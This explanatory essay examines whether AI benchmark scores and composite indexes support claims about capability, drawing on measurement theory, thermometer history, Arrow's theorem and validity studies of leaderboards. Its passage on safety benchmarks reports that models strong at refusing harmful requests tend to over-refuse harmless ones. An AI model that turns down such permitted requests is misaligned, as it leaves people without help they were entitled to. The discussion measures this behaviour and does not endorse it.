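# Comparing AI capability and risk scores across models and test conditions

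## What makes two scores comparable

People who build, buy or regulate AI models compare them by scores. Most scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is often the percentage that a model got right. Some come from people who vote between two models' replies, and others from testers who try to get a model to help with something harmful and count how often it complies. Readers then take the score as a sign of something broader, such as how capable or dangerous the model is. Measurement theory, a body of mathematics and philosophy that developed around physics and psychology, deals with whether that interpretation is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the theory's subject as the conditions under which relations among numbers can express relations among objects.

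If language model X scores 60% on a test of 100 questions and model Y scores 40%, X has answered 1.5 times as many questions correctly, but this doesn't show that X is 1.5 times as capable. Capability is a latent trait, a property that people infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. If the test's makers added 100 questions so easy that both models got all of them right, the scores would become 80% and 70%. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10 and the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.14, even though neither model had changed. X would still rank above Y, but a different choice of new questions could also have changed the order.

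### From an order to a number

In the representational theory of measurement, the most influential account, measurement starts with a comparison that needs no numbers, such as laying two rods side by side to see which is longer. If all such comparisons are consistent, people can give each rod a number so that the longer rod always gets the larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a mapping from an empirical structure (rods and "longer than") to a numerical one (numbers and "larger than"). For AI, the matching relation is "at least as capable as". A function f represents this relation if, for any models X and Y, f(X) ≥ f(Y) exactly when X is at least as capable as Y.

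Such a function f can exist only if the relation "at least as capable as" has two properties. Transitivity means that if X is at least as capable as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as capable as Z. Completeness means that for any two models, at least one is at least as capable as the other. If both hold and the list of models is finite, f always exists, because each model can be scored by the number of models it is at least as capable as. Without transitivity, no f exists, because "greater than or equal to" is transitive for numbers. Without completeness, any f would rank some pairs of models in which neither is at least as capable as the other.

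A capability ordering isn't guaranteed to be complete or transitive. One rule is to count a model as at least as capable as another if it solves every task the other solves. This rule is transitive, but it leaves most pairs of models unranked because each solves something the other misses. Another rule is to rank each pair by which model wins on more tasks. This ranks every pair, but it can produce a cycle. If three models finish in the order P, Q, R on one task, Q, R, P on another and R, P, Q on a third, then P beats Q on two of the three tasks, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists non-transitive and incomplete orderings among the obstacles to any theory of AI measurement, and concludes that a single linear scale for capability might not exist.

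The usual solution is to add up correct answers. Ranking by totals is always complete and transitive because totals are numbers, but the ranking depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has 50 coding questions and 50 law questions. X gets 90% of the coding questions and 30% of the law questions right, while Y gets 20% and 60%, so X scores 60 and Y scores 40. On a test with 20 coding questions and 80 law questions, the same rates give X 42 and Y 52, which puts Y ahead.

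Ties are a smaller problem. Models A and B may score too closely for the test to separate them, and so may B and C, even though A and C clearly differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about physical comparisons, which reveal only approximate equality, a relation that is not transitive.

### Scale types

A useful scale must at least rank what it measures. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) distinguished four types of scale by how much information they give beyond rank. Each type has its own permissible transformations, the rescalings that preserve all the information the numbers give about the world. The examples in the last column are Perrier's.

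| Scale | Permissible transformation | What the numbers convey | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps classes distinct | Same or different | Type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Also order | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Also how differences compare | A hypothetical capability score from a statistical model |
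| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Also ratios | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

When temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, equal differences stay equal, but ratios change. The conversion multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, so 10 °C, 20 °C and 30 °C become 50 °F, 68 °F and 86 °F. The two steps of 10 degrees become two steps of 18. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The factor of two depends on where the Celsius scale has its zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10 °C and 20 °C are about 283 K and 293 K, so the warmer temperature is only about 3.5% higher.

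Stevens also gave a practical test for identifying a scale's type. If a scale still serves its purpose after you add a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still serves its purpose after you square or cube the values, it is not even an interval scale.

Scale type depends on the measurement method as much as on the property being measured. Ranking minerals by which one scratches which gives only an order, from 1 to 10. Other methods measure hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. So even if today's tests give only ordinal capability scores, other tests might measure how far apart models are.

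The scale type of X and Y's percentage scores depends on what the scores are used to claim. As a share of 100 questions answered correctly, a percentage is more rigid than a ratio scale because it can't be rescaled at all. As a measure of capability, it may be only ordinal, in which case it ranks the models but doesn't show how far apart they are.

### Joining, mixing and balance

The oldest argument for measuring length on a ratio scale is that rods can be laid end to end. Joining two rods gives a longer one, and the order of joining makes no difference, so the physical operation behaves like addition. A row of equal rods can then serve as a ruler. Properties that add in this way when objects combine are called extensive quantities. Mass is an extensive quantity, and so is computing time, since two one-hour runs use two hours.

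Combining two equal cups of water at 20 °C doubles the volume but leaves the temperature at 20 °C. If one cup is at 20 °C and the other at 60 °C, the mixture settles near 40 °C, not 80 °C. Temperature is an intensive quantity, meaning that it does not add when objects combine. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature in this way in lectures excerpted by Today in Science History, noting that two pounds of water hold twice the heat of one pound at the same temperature. Benchmark percentages clearly do not add either, since nobody expects a model that scores 60% and one that scores 40% to score 100% when working together.

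Since temperatures do not add, "the same temperature" has to be defined another way. Two bodies have the same temperature if they would be in thermal equilibrium on contact, meaning that neither would change. When the two cups touch through a thin metal wall, heat flows from the warmer to the cooler until they reach this state. The definition works because equilibrium is transitive. If a thermometer is in equilibrium with one cup and then, at the same reading, with the other, the cups have the same temperature, even if they never touch. The direction of heat flow determines which body is warmer, but the size of a degree still has to be chosen.

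An equilibrium parameter, such as temperature, is an intensive value set by a balance between two sides. The counterpart in AI testing is the difficulty at which a model is as likely to succeed at a task as to fail. Two models with the same balance point are equal in that respect. A higher balance point ranks one model above another, but the distance between them depends on how the difficulty scale is spaced, just as the size of a degree depends on how the thermometer is marked.

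### How thermometers came to agree

Physicists took well over a century to work out how to space the marks on a thermometer, as the philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, without reference to anyone else's.

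The first remedy was to agree on fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, but water does not always boil at the same temperature. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that steam at standard pressure turned out to be a more reliable fixed point than boiling water.

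Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them. Makers could set a mercury, an alcohol and a water thermometer to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. But according to the NYU notes, when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. The liquids expand in different patterns as they warm, so at most one of the three thermometers could have evenly spaced degrees. Finding out which would require comparing each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, and measuring that would require a thermometer already known to be right.

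De Luc tried to test thermometer liquids without relying on another thermometer. He mixed known amounts of ice-cold and boiling water and calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be. When the calculated value was 40 on his scale from 0 to 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton objected that mixing proved little until someone established whether this was true.

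The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a minimum requirement that thermometers of the same kind agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one sort of glass read 360.5 °C and one made with another read 354 °C. Air thermometers that held air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. This agreement did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, and a thermometer with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees at 320 °C. Granados Mateo follows Chang in calling the process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one that corrects it. Lord Kelvin's absolute scale, which rests on the theory of heat engines, came out of the same process.

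Benchmarks scored from 0% to 100% have roughly the same problem as the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers. They share end points, at least in name, but 50% on one may not correspond to 50% on another, and the step from 40% to 60% may not equal the step from 60% to 80%. Regnault's check, which tests whether instruments of the same type agree, is easier to apply to benchmarks than De Luc's because it needs no prior theory of what capability is. Two halves of one benchmark should at least give similar results for the same models.

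### An interval scale without joining anything

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that a property can have more than an order even if it can't be measured by laying objects end to end, as length can. Many theorists had long held that such properties could only be ordered. Luce and Tukey's method, additive conjoint measurement, uses the joint effect of two properties on a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas, whose temperature and pressure together determine its volume. If the order of the volumes meets certain conditions, one can construct scales for temperature and pressure without already having a way to measure volume.

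For AI, the two properties could be a model's ability and a task's easiness, which together produce the success rate. Here is an invented example with three models and three sets of tasks.

| | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Model B | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Model C | 50% | 65% | 85% |

The method uses only the order of the nine cells, so squaring every percentage would make no difference. One condition is independence: the models must come in the same order on every set of tasks, and the sets in the same order for every model. The table meets it. The more demanding condition is double cancellation. Suppose ability and easiness really do add up, so that a larger sum always means a higher success rate. Two comparisons in the table then imply a third:

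- A does better on medium tasks (30%) than B on hard ones (25%), so A + medium > B + hard.
- B does better on easy tasks (70%) than C on medium ones (65%), so B + easy > C + medium.
- Add the two lines and cancel B and "medium", which stand on both sides. What remains is A + easy > C + hard.

So A must score higher on easy tasks than C does on hard ones, and it does, 55% to 50%. Data can fail this condition. If A had scored 48% on the easy tasks, every row and column would still be in order, but no choice of ability and easiness values could reproduce the table by addition.

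In the table, abilities of 0, 1 and 3 and easiness values of 0, 1.5 and 4 put all nine sums in the right order, but abilities of 0, 1 and 3.2 would work equally well. Nine cells limit the distances to a range but don't fix them. Luce and Narens (1983) set out how, with a fine enough range of models and tasks and a few further conditions, comparisons of more and less are enough to produce an interval scale, meaning an additive scale that is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

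### The same quantity, measured the same way

Two numbers on good scales can still measure different things. An estimand is the exact quantity that a tester wants a score to estimate, including the population of tasks and the conditions. "Coding ability" is too vague to be an estimand. "The share of all bug reports in these repositories that the model fixes in one attempt, with this harness and a one-hour limit" comes close. The harness is the software around the model, made up of its prompts, tools, memory and the loop that lets it act. If one developer reports the best of ten attempts and another reports a single attempt, their percentages have different estimands, and rescaling can't convert one into the other without further data.

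Going from a score to a claim involves two steps, which fail for different reasons. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, distinguishes generalising to more questions of the same kind from generalising to the underlying property. Sampling statistics help with the first step. With 100 questions each, the twenty-point gap between X and Y has a standard error of roughly seven points, assuming the two results are independent, so the order would probably hold on fresh questions from the same source. More questions would shrink that error but wouldn't show whether the test measures the underlying property. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose makers took the questions from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings are stable from run to run, but the top models are the ones whose training data included the site, and the benchmark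 measures memory of particular solutions.

In that example the test breaks measurement invariance, which requires that systems with the same level of a trait get the same expected score, whatever else differs between them. In symbols, if θ is the trait and g is any other feature of the system, such as its developer or training data, the expected score given θ and g must equal the expected score given θ alone. Regnault's mercury thermometers violated the same requirement, since their readings depended on the glass as well as the heat. In AI testing, even trivial features can affect scores. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter mentions the format of the prompt, and also the tendency of many language models to choose a certain position among multiple-choice answers more often, which raises their score when the right answer is in that position. Testers can look for the problem by comparing groups of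 models with matching scores on the rest of the test and checking whether some questions are still harder for one group than for another.

### Does the scale type limit the statistics?

Stevens concluded from his classification of scales that a statistic suits a scale only if the scale's permissible transformations leave the statistic's meaning intact. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the reasoning using length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion should not depend on which one somebody picked. Stevens's rule allows the median on ordinal scales but rules out the mean. Suppose one developer's two models score 50 and 50, and another's score 10 and 80. The first developer has the higher mean, 50 against 45. Squaring the scores keeps their order, so it is permissible on an ordinal scale, but it gives the second developer the higher mean, 3,250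 against 2,500.

Stevens allowed exceptions to the rule. He conceded that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that psychologists who took means anyway often got fruitful results. He granted the practice a "pragmatic sanction" but warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

The best-known attack on the rule is a humorous two-page note, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953). It imagines a professor who sells shirt numbers from a machine. The numbers are nominal because they only tell players apart, but first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician compares the mean of the 1,600 numbers the students bought (50.3) with the mean of all the numbers in the machine (54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0) and concludes that chance would hardly ever produce such a gap. When the professor protests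 that nobody may add such numbers, the statistician answers that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers represent. The forbidden calculation therefore supports a sensible conclusion, that somebody tampered with the machine.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argued more broadly that scale type depends on the question being asked, not on the data. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, and 126 won. One guest checked whether the number matched her own, which is a nominal use. She then looked around and doubted that 126 people were there, which treats the same number as a count. They also argued that percentages, which are bounded at 0 and 100, don't fit any of Stevens's four types. An analyst who lets a supposed scale type determine in advance which calculations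 are allowed will miss patterns.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) defend Stevens well against Lord's parable in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. They point out that the statistician draws a conclusion about the machine, not the players. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but they lie on an interval scale as evidence of how strongly the machine is biased towards low numbers, so it is legitimate to take their mean. The parable is therefore consistent with Stevens's rule, which it was meant to refute.

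This answer keeps the rule but drops the idea that the scale type can be identified from the figures alone. That concession is much of what Velleman and Wilkinson wanted. They in turn accept that, after an analysis, one should ask whether the data can plausibly support the type of scale the conclusion needs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to ask. Both sides give similar advice about AI scores. The mean of several percentages is a good estimate of how many questions a model would get right on a certain mix. Reading it as an average amount of capability is doubtful, because that requires equal differences in score to represent equal differences in capability.

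### Are the traits quantities at all?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has a more radical complaint. In *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (2004), he defines measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude of a quantitative attribute and a unit. This presupposes that the attribute has quantitative structure. Whether ability does is an empirical question, because a property can come in greater and lesser degrees without there being distances between them. Michell argues that psychometricians, who build tests of ability and personality, take this structure for granted. They fit models in which ability is a number from the outset, then treat the resulting numbers as measurements. He asks for evidence of the sort that the cancellation test provides, but doesn't require that abilities can be joined end to end, since he accepts that some quantities can't be.

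One reply is that psychometrics already has such evidence. The Rasch model is the simplest member of item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer ability and question difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. *Fundamental Measurement*, a short note on the model, quotes the psychologist Hubert Brogden, who argued in 1977 that if the model fits, cancellation holds and people and questions share an interval scale. The note also offers a joining operation, in which two people work on a question independently until they agree, and their abilities relative to that question add. This is arithmetically correct. If both have a 60% chance, their odds of 1.5 multiply to 2.25, and the pair is right about 69% of the time when they agree. But if both have a 40% chance, the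 pair is right only 31% of the time, so joining makes them worse, whereas joining two rods always makes a longer one. The abilities also add only if the two people's errors are independent, so two copies of a model that always give the same answer gain nothing from being joined.

Good fit to a Rasch model can be weak evidence of additive structure. The model assumes that structure, so any success rates it produces automatically satisfy cancellation. The evidence therefore comes entirely from how closely the real answers match the model, and a small or noisy data set may match well enough even when the structure is absent. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a related problem, in which a theory with two related abilities can imply exactly the same correlations between scores as a theory with one general ability plus specific ones.

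Mari, Maul and colleagues (2017) reject Michell's starting point. They argue that quantification is neither necessary nor sufficient for measurement, so a well-founded ordering could count as measurement. Even if so, an ordering doesn't justify claims about differences or ratios, and Michell's demand for evidence seems fair there. Anyone who claims that one model's lead over a second is twice its lead over a third should give some evidence that differences in capability can be compared in size. Cancellation tests on tables of models and tasks would be a start.

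### Declaring the scale

Perrier's 2025 paper proposes that AI researchers write down such commitments. For every measurement claim, they would state the objects and the relations among them, the numbers and their structure, the mapping from the objects to the numbers, and the transformations that leave the claim's meaning unchanged.

For X and Y, the form might be filled in as follows. The objects are two named models, each with a stated harness, and the relation is "answers at least as many of these 100 questions". The numbers are the percentages from 0 to 100 in their usual order, and the mapping gives each model its percentage of correct answers. No transformation is permissible, because the claim is about that percentage itself. If the developer wants to claim instead that X is more capable than Y, the relation in the first item has to change, and someone must explain how to establish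 the new relation by means other than the same 100 answers. Any increasing function of the scores is then permissible, so the developer can't claim that X is "20 points more capable".

Perrier sketches this form in an extended abstract without data, and ties it to a working hypothesis that AI systems have stable hidden attributes to measure. Using the form would expose many careless ratios. However, it would not reveal whether a developer had tested for the interval scale they declare, because the four items state the assumptions and require no evidence that they hold. The form also has no separate line for the population of tasks or measurement invariance, so both would have to go into the description of the objects.

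## Averages and rankings across many benchmarks

Someone choosing between models usually has scores from many benchmarks and wants one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic and Google both cite the index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it in late 2026 with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists two lower-scoring Meta models, Muse Wonder at 44 and the much cheaper Muse Ember at 36.

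### Nine tests and their weights

The table follows Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1 of the index.

| Category | Evaluation | Tasks | What the score is | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | Elo rating, rescaled | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | Share of objectives met, with zero for a task if the model breaks a guardrail | 5% |
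| | GDP.pdf | 100 | Share of attempts that meet every criterion | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Marks from tests and a rubric, with zero for failing any blocking check | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Share of command-line tasks completed | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | Share of command-line tasks completed | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | Share of physics problems solved | 10% |
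| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | Accuracy (10%) and one minus the hallucination rate (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | Share of questions answered correctly | 10% |

The weights are a judgement about what matters, and a firm that wants a coding assistant could reasonably give coding 60% instead of 25%. Rescaling the scores also affects how much each benchmark counts, but less visibly. An Elo rating is computed from head-to-head comparisons, here mostly of the files that models produce. Artificial Analysis converts it to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore adds 10 percentage points on AA-Briefcase and, at a weight of 15%, 1.5 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled that effect without changing the 15% weight listed in the table.

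A test on which all the leading models score alike has almost no effect on their ranking, whatever its weight, which is one reason to replace such tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because models had saturated it.

The total can also hide uneven scores across categories. In *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), part of his gallery of model designs, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same total but suit different buyers.

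### What 65, 44 and 36 support

On this mix of tasks, Fable 5.2 earns more weighted points than Muse Wonder, which earns more than Muse Ember, and chance is an unlikely explanation for that order. If the tasks in the eight evaluations other than AA-Briefcase are random draws from larger pools, they give a model's total a standard error of at most about 1.5 points, most of it from the small science and coding tests. The gaps of 8 and 21 points are much larger than that error, but a one-point gap would be within it. Artificial Analysis described scores of 61 and 60 as "effectively tied" in *Opus 5* (2026).

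A ratio of index scores does not measure relative intelligence. Muse Ember costs $0.14 per index task and Muse Wonder $6.95, so Ember can be said to cost 2% as much, because money has a true zero. Ember also earns 82% as many weighted points, but that does not mean it has 82% of Wonder's intelligence, because zero points means only that a model failed nine particular tests. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Wonder is 21 points and the gap between Wonder and Ember is 8, but this does not show that the first difference in capability is more than twice as large, since nobody has shown that a point is worth the same at 40 as at 60.

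The scores also depend on a model's reasoning setting. The figures for Meta's models are for their "max" setting, and Muse Wonder drops to 41 at "high". Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at its max setting than at low, at about ten times the cost per task, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of version 5. The gap between two settings of the same model can therefore be larger than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder.

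Comparisons over time are the weakest use of the index, because its makers keep changing the tests. When version 4.0 arrived in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. A week later, in its announcement of version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 60. Fable 5's 64.9 in June and Fable 5.2's 65 in late 2026 come from different sets of tests, so the two nearly identical scores aren't directly comparable. The June figure also reflects the work of two models, because Anthropic's software passed safety-flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks.

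Even a change of grader can shift scores. Claude Opus 5 rose from 61 to 63 in August when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that mark the answers and updated one test. ITHome reports that the leader's margin over the best open-weight model (one whose developer offers it for download) also grew, from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5, which relies far more on private questions and long agent tasks. The 12-point gap is to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, had promised the weights but not yet released them. The best models that people could already download trailed by 26 points. The wider gap may mean that developers had tuned those models to public questions, or that the models are worse at agent work, but readers can't tell which from the total scores. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons across years, using an approach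 borrowed from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### An average that reverses

An average can put either of two models first, depending on the scale. Suppose models A and B take two benchmarks.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Mean score | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 65 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 70% | 62% | 66 | 0.67 |

B has the higher plain mean. The last column instead averages log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A's 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. Its 40% becomes −0.41, and B's 70% and 62% become 0.85 and 0.49. A leads on this average because the same percentage-point difference is larger in log-odds when the success rates are near 0% or 100%. A's 20-point advantage on benchmark 1 is 1.35 units of log-odds, while B's 22-point advantage on benchmark 2 is only 0.90.

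Both calculations keep the order of the models on each benchmark, so both are permissible if the scores are only ordinal. The right choice depends on what the reader wants to estimate. A buyer whose work resembles the two benchmarks in equal parts should use the plain mean and pick B, which will complete one more task in every hundred. A small change in that mix would favor A, which has the higher weighted mean once benchmark 1 counts for more than about 52%.

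The argument for averaging log-odds rests on the Rasch model, in which a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly equal its ability minus the question's difficulty. This suggests that the average would recover ability. However, if the Rasch model held with a single ability across both benchmarks, A could not be truly better on one and worse on the other. A's mixed results therefore reflect either sampling error or at least two abilities, and with two abilities the analyst must still choose weights. Log-odds also become infinite at 0% and 100%, so one perfect score would outweigh all the others.

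### Ranks instead of scores

Ranks seem to avoid the problem because they use only the order of the scores. A common method is the mean win rate, which Stanford University's HELM leaderboard used in its early versions. The analyst calculates the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, then averages these shares.

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five benchmarks, giving A a win rate of 60% and B 40%. A third developer then releases model C, which comes last on those three benchmarks and scores below B but above A on the other two.

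| | Benchmarks 1 to 3 | Benchmarks 4 and 5 | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | First | Last | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | Second | First | 40% | 70% |
| Model C | Last | Second | – | 20% |

B now scores half a win on each of benchmarks 1 to 3 for beating C, and a full win on each of benchmarks 4 and 5, for a total of 3.5 out of 5. A still has 3 out of 5. B has overtaken A even though neither model's answers have changed and C is worse than B on every benchmark.

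The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever formula removes this kind of trouble altogether. Treat the benchmarks as voters and the models as candidates. With at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule for turning the separate rankings into one complete and transitive ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every benchmark puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
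- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks order A and B.
- No single benchmark dictates the result.

Mean win rate breaks the third condition, as the example with C showed. Ordering each pair of models by which one wins on a majority of benchmarks meets that condition but can produce a cycle, as it did for models P, Q and R. A leaderboard that ranks models by a single benchmark meets every condition except the ban on dictators.

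The remaining option is to stop requiring that the rule work for every set of rankings. Conflicts seldom arise if the benchmarks rank models in mostly the same order, but then the extra benchmarks add little. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found this trade-off in real leaderboards, seven that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the model rankings differed between a leaderboard's tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking.

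Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that start from rankings. Averaging fixed scores gives A and B the same totals whether or not C is included. Artificial Analysis preserves this property by freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index. But averaging assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth a known number of points on another, and that assumption caused the reversal in the earlier example.

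### How much the benchmarks share

How serious this is depends on how much benchmarks disagree. Researchers can study this with factor analysis, which explains why scores rise and fall together using a few unobserved variables, called factors. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face ranked open models by six benchmarks. These covered knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, following instructions, "soft" reasoning over stories, and a mixture of hard tasks.

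The researchers compared six possible structures on repeated samples of questions and tested each on held-out answers. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. One general factor alone reached 0.90. A bifactor model, in which each question depends on the general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark, reached 0.95. Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, also reached 0.95 but were the worst at reproducing the correlations among questions.

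That is good evidence that the six benchmarks have much in common, but weaker evidence that each benchmark's name describes what is distinct about it. When the researchers shuffled questions among the benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Whichever structure they used, some pairs of questions remained more alike than the factors could explain.

Hardy and colleagues then used generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. The interaction rows below are sums of several of their separate estimates.

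| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor who submitted the model | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type, such as chat model or merged model | 1.9% |
| Combinations of contributor, architecture and deployment type | 12.5% |
| Combinations of these with the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

The 43.1% reflects benchmark difficulty, which can't affect the ranking because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score. The 14.8% covers cases where certain kinds of model do better on some benchmarks than on others, so the ranking can change with the mix of benchmarks. The contributor's share is larger than those of architecture and deployment type combined. Contributor is a proxy for training data, computing power, tuning methods and even how well people documented their models, so its large share doesn't mean that a contributor's name causes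 good scores.

The team also ranked the models by the general factor after adjusting for size, contributor and tuning. The new ranking was broadly similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%. This doesn't prove that the leaderboard put the wrong models at the top, because the general factor leaves out whatever is specific to one benchmark, which is what some buyers want. A total score includes these specific effects but combines gains with losses. Instruction-tuned models, for instance, scored far higher on the factor specific to following instructions and lower on the one specific to soft reasoning, though the second effect was much less stable.

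### Do benchmarks measure what their names say?

The categories of an index, such as "science" and "coding", make sense only if the tests in each category measure the same concept. Psychologists check this in two ways. Tests of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted both checks to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and compared the resulting rankings. They set aside four benchmarks that hardly separated the models and four whose results depended too much on the answer format, which left 48.

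Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same ability tended to rank models similarly, but so did most benchmarks of different abilities. For example, rankings on a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as well as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks. Only summarisation produced distinct rankings. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they were meant to measure the same property, and correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were frequently near zero or negative.

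In some cases the test format mattered more than the topic. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that a language model judges. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did, but differently from the refusal tests with free answers.

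BBQ's label as a test of social bias can mislead, because its scores also depend on how well a model reasons. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model may answer John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias.

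If reasoning and knowledge tests rank models alike, the weights given to them hardly affect the overall ranking. Weights matter more for safety tests, because models that do well on refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless ones. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would both average 50, since each would score 100 on one test and 0 on the other.

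Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement doesn't always mean the tests are faulty, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. They didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing capability benchmarks, so reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct skills that improve together as models get better.

### One order or many

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) reject a single scale for general intelligence, which they define as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. To reduce that ability to one number, someone must divide all possible goals and environments into types and give each type a weight. They argue that no choice of types and weights is better justified than all the others, so for any formula that gives a system one score, an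 equally plausible formula gives a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman skill in some areas with errors that few people would make. They also argue that IQ tests don't help, because puzzle-solving may go along with wider abilities in humans but not in machines.

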